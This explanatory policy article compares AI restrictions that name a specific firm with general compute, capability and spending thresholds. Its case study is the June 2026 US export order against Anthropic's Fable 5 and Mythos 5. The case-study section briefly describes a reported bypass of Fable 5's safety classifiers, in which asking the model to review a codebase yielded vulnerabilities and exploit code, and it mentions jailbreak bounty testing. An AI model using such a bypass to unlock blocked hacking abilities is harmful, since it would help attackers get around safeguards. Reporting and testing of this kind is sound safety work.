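# Firm-specific and capability-based restrictions on AI, and their strategic effects

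## Two ways to restrict an AI developer

Governments have begun to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI), largely because they fear that a capable model will help someone mount a cyberattack or give a hostile state a military advantage. A restriction may bar a company from releasing a model or serving foreign customers, or it may only require the company to test the model and report the results. It can name a particular developer or model, or it can set a criterion and bind everyone who meets it. Developers, their rivals and foreign governments may respond differently to these two approaches. The choice between them became a practical question in 2026, when the US government acted against one developer's models before Congress had written any general rule for such models.

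A *named restriction* (or firm-specific restriction) is a legal limit that applies to a developer or model because an order, a list or a law identifies it. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that imposed a licence requirement on two of its Claude models by name (*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review). The letter did not apply to any other developer.

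A *general trigger* is a published criterion that brings any firm or model meeting it under a rule. The best-known criterion is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 would have required safety plans from the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the governor vetoed it. That figure is a clear example of a *compute threshold*, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines it at length. A *capability threshold* is a general trigger set at a measured level of what a model can do.

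### Four separate questions

Arguments about restrictions that name a specific firm tend to include complaints that have little to do with naming. It helps to ask separately how a restriction identifies the party it binds, whether officials publish the reason for it, how the party can be released from it, and whether it also binds rivals whose models pose the same risk.

A restriction's scope doesn't determine how transparent it is. Congress restricted TikTok by name in 2024, and the committee behind the law published its reasons in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417*. A broader scheme can be secret. When Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October, the Trump administration had still not released its framework for reviewing AI models, and one open question was which models the framework covers.

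An *is-informed letter* is a confidential notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter can still bind a company after Commerce stops enforcing a general rule. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce a licensing rule covering AI chips worldwide, but an Nvidia official said the chipmaker still could not ship certain chips because it had received its own letter, Shepparton News reported.

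The *Entity List* is Commerce's public list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on it. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* requires reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is so broad that few firms could use it to predict whether they will be listed, and the committee doesn't have to list everyone who meets it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. It may also send a private letter instead of listing a party publicly. BIS may not put a US person on the list, which is one reason why an export restriction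 on an American developer's models is more likely to come by letter.

A *sanctions list* is harsher. Americans may not deal with the people and firms on the Treasury Department's main list, the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to those people or firms. Treasury has no direct counterpart to the is-informed letter, according to Harvard Law Review.

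A *procurement ban* stops government bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying from a named supplier. The nearest example involving an AI developer is the Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes that label as usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

A *consent decree* is a court order that settles a government lawsuit on terms the defendant accepts, and it binds only that defendant. *Designation* is an official decision that a particular firm or model meets a general standard and is therefore subject to the rules attached to that standard. A *statutory threshold* is a number that the legislature writes into law. Each developer compares its own figures with that number, so no official decision about a particular firm or model is needed.

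| Instrument | Whom it binds | Published reason | Way out | Equally risky rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | No | A licence, or Commerce withdraws the letter | Free unless they get letters too |
| Entity List | Foreign parties on the list | Yes, usually brief | Written request and a unanimous vote | Free until the committee adds them |
| Sanctions list | Parties on the list, and firms they own | Yes, usually brief | Petition to Treasury | Free until Treasury adds them |
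| Procurement ban | The supplier that the agency or Congress names | Varies | The government reverses itself, or a court intervenes | Free |
| Consent decree | The defendant that agreed to it | Yes, in the lawsuit | Expiry, or the court's permission | Free |
| Designation | Firms that officials find to meet the standard | Usually | Ceasing to meet the standard | Bound once officials reach them |
| Statutory threshold | Everyone over the line | Yes, in the law and its record | Dropping below the line | Bound, if the line tracks the risk |

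Despite the similar names, the Entity List consists of specific names, while *entity-based regulation* covers every firm above a general size or spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue for entity-based regulation, offer sample wording that defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, so an informed reader could probably guess which firms would be covered. The rule is still general, because a company is covered when it meets the spending test and stops being covered when it no longer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating the firm instead of the model because companies change more slowly than their products, and because some dangers, such as careless guarding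 of an algorithmic secret, are not tied to any one model.

### When only one model fits

Suppose a legislature requires a licence for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and only one model can do so at the time. The law then covers a *single-firm class*, a general category that only one firm or model fits. At first, the law works the same way as one that names the firm. Competitors can keep selling their models, and the firm's lawyers may well suspect that the legislators were targeting their client.

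A rule based on a capability test that only one developer's model currently passes will also cover a rival's next model if it passes, without a new decision to target the rival. The first developer can also escape the rule by changing its model until it no longer passes, whereas a named developer stays on a list until an official removes it. A single-firm class therefore belongs with the general triggers, as long as the criterion follows the risk. Drafters can still single out a firm without naming it, for example by covering any developer founded in a certain year with headquarters in a certain city. One rough check is whether the law's sponsors would keep the criterion if a company they liked met it first.

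People may disagree about how many models a capability-based restriction would cover. In June 2026, the government's side described a flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 as grave. Anthropic replied that the flaw exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. If Anthropic was right, a capability threshold set to cover Fable 5 would also have covered OpenAI.

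### A law that does both

The 2024 U.S. law on TikTok, the short-video platform, combines a named restriction with a general clause. The law, *Public Law 118-50*, makes it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States, and defines that term in two ways. One definition covers any application operated by TikTok, its parent company ByteDance, or certain of their subsidiaries and successors. The other covers applications from any company that a foreign adversary controls, if the company has more than a million monthly users who can post and share content and the President determines that it poses a significant threat to national security. Control includes a stake of 20 percent or more held by owners based in an adversary country.

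Congress attached much heavier procedural requirements to the general clause. Before using it, the President must publish a notice and, at least 30 days before the determination, send Congress a public report that explains the security concern and describes what the owner would have to sell. The prohibition starts 270 days after the determination. None of these steps applied to TikTok, because Congress had made the judgment itself. TikTok's 270 days ran from the law's enactment and ended on 19 January 2025. Under either route, a company can avoid the prohibition through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that in the President's judgment ends the adversary's control.

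The general clause also served as a fallback: if a court held the law invalid as applied to the named companies, the President could still designate TikTok under the general definition. The government never needed it, because the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to TikTok in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in January 2025. The justices reviewed the provision naming TikTok on its own and did not rely on the general clause to justify it. They declined to consider an exemption for product and travel review sites because it applies only to the general clause. In their view, TikTok's scale, the vast amount of sensitive data it collects and its exposure to Chinese control justified singling it out. They wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

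On the four questions, the statute is best read as two restrictions, both of which a company can escape by divesting the application. The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* summarises the statute as a power to designate any application that meets certain criteria. That accurately describes one restriction but omits the other, which names TikTok.

### The case for each

The usual case for naming a firm begins with speed, but naming does not guarantee it. A new regulation ordinarily requires a published draft and a period for public comment, whereas an is-informed letter, as Rozenshtein explains, imposes its licence requirement at once. The letter is fast because it skips those steps, while a statute that names a firm still has to pass. President Trump first acted against TikTok by executive order in August 2020. Federal courts blocked the resulting prohibitions because they exceeded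 his powers under the statute he had relied on, negotiations with ByteDance through 2021 and 2022 failed, and the ban that Congress eventually wrote took effect more than four years after the first order.

Another advantage of an order against one model is precision, since it leaves every other product alone. A criterion can cover harmless models and miss worrying ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding, would almost certainly not have met the California threshold.

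Naming also works when nobody yet knows how to write the criterion. Researchers disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them, so Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should use a spending threshold as its trigger instead of those properties. The same disagreement supports naming at least as strongly, since an official may have good evidence about one model long before anyone can define the class it belongs to. Export controls on chips developed in roughly this order. BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022 and followed them with a general rule that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

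Defenders of general triggers answer that companies can plan around a published threshold but not around a letter they have yet to receive. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, a group of senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that it gave customers a reason to turn to Chinese models. Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that a bipartisan group in the House asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment. But an unpublished framework gives developers little more predictability than a letter would.

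A general trigger also treats similar cases alike, to the extent that its threshold tracks risk. At a defence industry conference in 2023, a lawyer complained that the letters failed to do this, Export Compliance Daily reported.

Finally, general rules are harder to abuse. An official with a grudge can quickly name a company in a letter. To do the same damage with a general rule, he has to find a criterion that his target meets and the companies he favors do not, publish it, and defend it to people who can see whom it spares. Naming a company also invites suspicion even when the motive is sound. Just Security noted that, because Commerce had published no reason for acting against Anthropic alone, some people speculated that the government was targeting the company. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able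 to block dangerous models, but he also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

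## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

The order against Anthropic began with a kind of model that the company at first kept off general sale. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the model on a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, and estimates that the job would take a person about 20 hours.

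President Trump responded to such models on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack capabilities, and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. Developers could then volunteer a covered model for up to 30 days of government inspection before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

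The disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under that one section, and a later clause preserves their existing legal powers. Commerce used one of those powers, its authority over exports, ten days later.

### Eighteen days

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity restrictions lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests on subjects such as hacking and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that outside testers seeking a reward had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. It also disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

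The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times ran its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country, or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

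Lutnick had not barred Americans from using either model, but Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign persons, which export law broadly defines as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Andrew Reddie (2026) remarked in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

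Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. He had weighed the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards adequate for certain partners, so he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The licence requirement still applied to everyone else, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

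The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This is understandable, since officials could vet a short list of organisations, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public and its safety depended on the classifiers.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Lutnick wrote in his letter that the company had committed to look for and deal with security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff and computing power for government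 testing, and advance copies of its threat reports.

Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The first condition is more troubling for Anthropic, since circumstances can change without the company doing anything.

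### Is access an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules made under that Act, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

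The trouble with the order is that very little left the country. A customer abroad sends a prompt and gets back an answer, while the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on servers in the United States. Commerce had for years treated such access as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the rule that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and critics infer that BIS lacked this power. But legislatures sometimes pass a bill to confirm an existing power, so the opinions seem to me the better evidence.

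Foreigners inside the United States raise a separate difficulty. The regulations treat a "release" of technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. But a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review noted that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology itself.

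Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review answered with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

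Rozenshtein considered a theory that would serve the government better. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But that would cover only the dangerous answers. To justify barring all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them, and that depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

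Lutnick applied the order worldwide, which is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about particular countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

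### What the bypass showed

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both sides (reportedly Amazon) had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw. He denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government, including the one over the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

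Events support part of this, since the controls were lifted after Anthropic installed a patch. The alleged refusal matters most because, if true, it would make the order a last resort. Anthropic did not address it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) or its announcement of 30 June. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about it in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether Commerce had requested a voluntary fix and how long it had given the company. The news site Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the order was also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass.

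Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When it later reviewed Amazon's report, it found that the model had identified a number of vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same task, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

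Those tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a large financial stake in the result. The AI Security Institute provides an indirect outside check, because its published results cover Mythos Preview and not Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5, the newer model, as comparable or somewhat stronger.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, and was the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result suggests a real lead. The models were almost level on shorter hacking exercises. Under a tight limit on how much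 text a model could process, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and solved the sixth reliably once the testers lifted the limit.

The institute did not test whether rivals could find the particular flaws in Amazon's report, so Anthropic's main claim still rests on the company's own evidence. It did find that GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos in general hacking ability, but Anthropic had itself advertised Mythos 5 as the strongest cybersecurity model in the world. Officials could reasonably worry about what a broader bypass of Fable 5 would unlock, particularly since British testers had already made progress towards one.

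Restricting Anthropic alone is harder to defend. Even a threshold set at Mythos's full capability, well above the work in Amazon's report, would have come close to covering GPT-5.5 and, depending on the test, might have covered it.

### Review by one department

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He testified that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,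 was responsible for the assessment.

Kessler's answer is easier to accept for section 744.22, which provides for letters of this kind, than for section 4817. The four House members had written in June that section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology subject to control, and they asked whether Commerce had complied. Kessler's general account of how letters work does not answer that question.

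The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy in private letters, each sent to one company, when they should be writing open rules that bind all companies alike. Some Republicans were uneasy as well. Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before funding more enforcement, and Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Several departments vote before a foreign company goes on the Entity List, but by Kessler's account an American developer can lose its foreign customers on the decision of a single department.

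### From a letter to a practice

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned an open launch but, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to a report in The Information summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before criminals or hostile governments got access.

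OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It also judged a limited start to be the surest route to a wide release within weeks. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing about a third as much text. Although the two companies' models were roughly similar in ability, Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties and OpenAI received a request. OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026). One difference is that OpenAI had not yet launched, so officials could ask it to wait without recalling anything. Showing officials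 a model beforehand cannot fully explain the different treatment, because Anthropic had also worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June order effectively turned the voluntary scheme into compulsory licensing. The think tank, a critic of the administration, grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects that the president now controls releases in secret and without authority from Congress, and could favour one company over another. It takes OpenAI's compliance as a sign that the threat worked.

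Timing alone does not prove that. In the executive order, ten days before Anthropic received its letter, Trump had already described early government access and jointly chosen partners, so OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway. Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

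The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The prospect of another letter helps close those gaps, and supporters of testing before release may well see that as a benefit. But it also undoes most of the promise that there would be no mandatory licensing. Testing before release was probably coming in some form, and the June order made it much harder for developers to refuse.

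Only a small group knows what the practice now requires. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's statement in early August that the framework was finished. Ana Maria Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. At the end of the month, Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reported that the deadline had passed without a publicly confirmed framework, which differs from the official's account mostly over what counts as confirmation.

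In September, a coalition from left and right called for the framework to be published. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

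Restrictions that began with one named developer have therefore spread to at least one of its main rivals, but they have not become a general trigger. The executive order calls for a capability threshold, but the threshold is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer may learn that its model is covered without learning whether a competitor's model passed the same test. Congress could replace this arrangement with a published standard, but as of 4 December none of the three major proposals that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*, including the FRONTIER Act, had become law.

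## How general triggers work and how firms avoid them

The June executive order sorts models by a classified score for hacking ability, while the EU, California and New York wrote public numerical thresholds into law. The quantities these laws use are proxies for danger, so a firm that wants to escape a rule will look for a way to change its number while keeping the product.

| Rule | Line | Who measures | When | What follows |
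|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | The developer, subject to the Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the line, or of knowing that the model will | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | From the start of training; revenue from the previous year | Published reports and safety framework, incident reports |
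| New York RAISE Act | The same two lines | The developer, which registers with the state | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration and fees |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyberattack ability | Federal agencies | Before release | Voluntary inspection for up to 30 days |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | The developer's accountants | Previous year's spending, or this year's plans | Left open |

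### Three laws

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, about 1,000 of these chips would take a year to reach the European compute line, and about 10,000 would take a year to reach the American one. Training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, a rate that would cover the gap between the two lines in about 20 months.

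Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. A covered developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers that hold it. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers in August 2026, but developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

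California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's library of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. Such a developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

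Heavier duties apply to a *large* frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for catastrophic capabilities and what it does when it finds them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

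Each developer therefore sets a capability threshold in its own framework, and it breaks the law if it ignores that threshold. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and possibly SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. To avoid such disputes, a developer could write a looser framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

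New York first adopted its own test for large developers, then switched to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said that legislators had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost a developer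 $1 million and a later one $3 million.

New York remains stricter in some ways. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large frontier developer must also file a statement identifying its owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so in practice the revenue threshold determines which developers face much legal risk.

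The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the deadline for registering. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and that New York opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

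### Why legislators count compute

A capability threshold seems more direct than a compute threshold, since what a model can do is closer to what people fear. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure and may not be settled. They also worry that a trigger based on test results would discourage developers from testing.

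Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (late 2024) points out that if the law had no cheap way to sort models, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities. Only the largest companies could afford that, and testers would spend most of their time on plainly harmless models.

Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and testing requirements, and the test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Compute suits this role because it is easy to calculate, tracks both capability and cost, and can be checked by outsiders such as cloud companies. On this view, the crudeness of compute as a measure of risk matters less because crossing the threshold brings scrutiny rather than a ban.

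They also argue that compute thresholds are hard to game. For a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker, and usually less dangerous, model, so avoidance still serves the regulator's aim. The argument depends on the link between training compute and capability, which has weakened since they wrote.

### What the count misses

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question. The computation it spends on answering, known as *inference compute*, doesn't count towards any of the three legal thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and that it was unlikely to have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer might also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task. Each could be under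 the threshold, and the law would not add their compute together.

Transformer replied that lawmakers could also count reinforcement learning or inference compute, or cover any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It conceded that the last option was "a bit of a fudge". Inference compute is hard to count because the developer doesn't know in advance how long its customers will run the model.

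Distillation creates another gap, because most of the computation behind a distilled model's abilities went into the original model. New York's Act as Hochul first signed it, in the New York State Senate's version, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The March amendments removed that clause. California's wording counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which probably doesn't reach a new model that a rival trains from scratch on the original model's outputs. A recital to the EU's AI Act goes further by counting computation used to generate synthetic data.

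People can disagree about the total compute used to train even a single ordinary model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates covered only the final large training run. Heim and Koessler would also count only that run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected the share to rise.

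Those stages can improve a model far more than the compute they use would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. California and New York count such work, which seems right, but someone then has to decide what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it crashes and restarts, and whether failed experiments count at all. They also ask what happens when a covered model invents a training method that needs less compute, and the developer uses it to build a model that falls below the threshold. If states answer differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

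Heim and Koessler would reply that compute is growing fourfold a year, so a model near the threshold will soon have successors well above it. That is a good answer for firms that keep scaling up, but a poor one for a firm trying to stay just below the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. The George Washington article cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that pace held, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when California enacted SB 53 would have needed only about half as much by the following summer, and the law would not have covered it. Meanwhile, cheaper computing brings a growing number of ordinary developers over the threshold, so the same threshold can cover too many firms and still miss some dangerous models.

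### Counting money instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond by dropping the model from the trigger. Their sample clause uses a $1 billion threshold only as an illustration, and they would also consider a different sum, a test based on compute spending alone, or a combination of the two. They define the relevant research by its aim of training models on large, varied datasets to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at a roughly human level.

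This avoids several problems with counting compute. A small reasoning model is covered because its developer is, so regulators don't have to decide how much training went into it. They also don't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals any major capabilities it had found in any of its systems, and report separately before a decision likely to add substantially to those capabilities.

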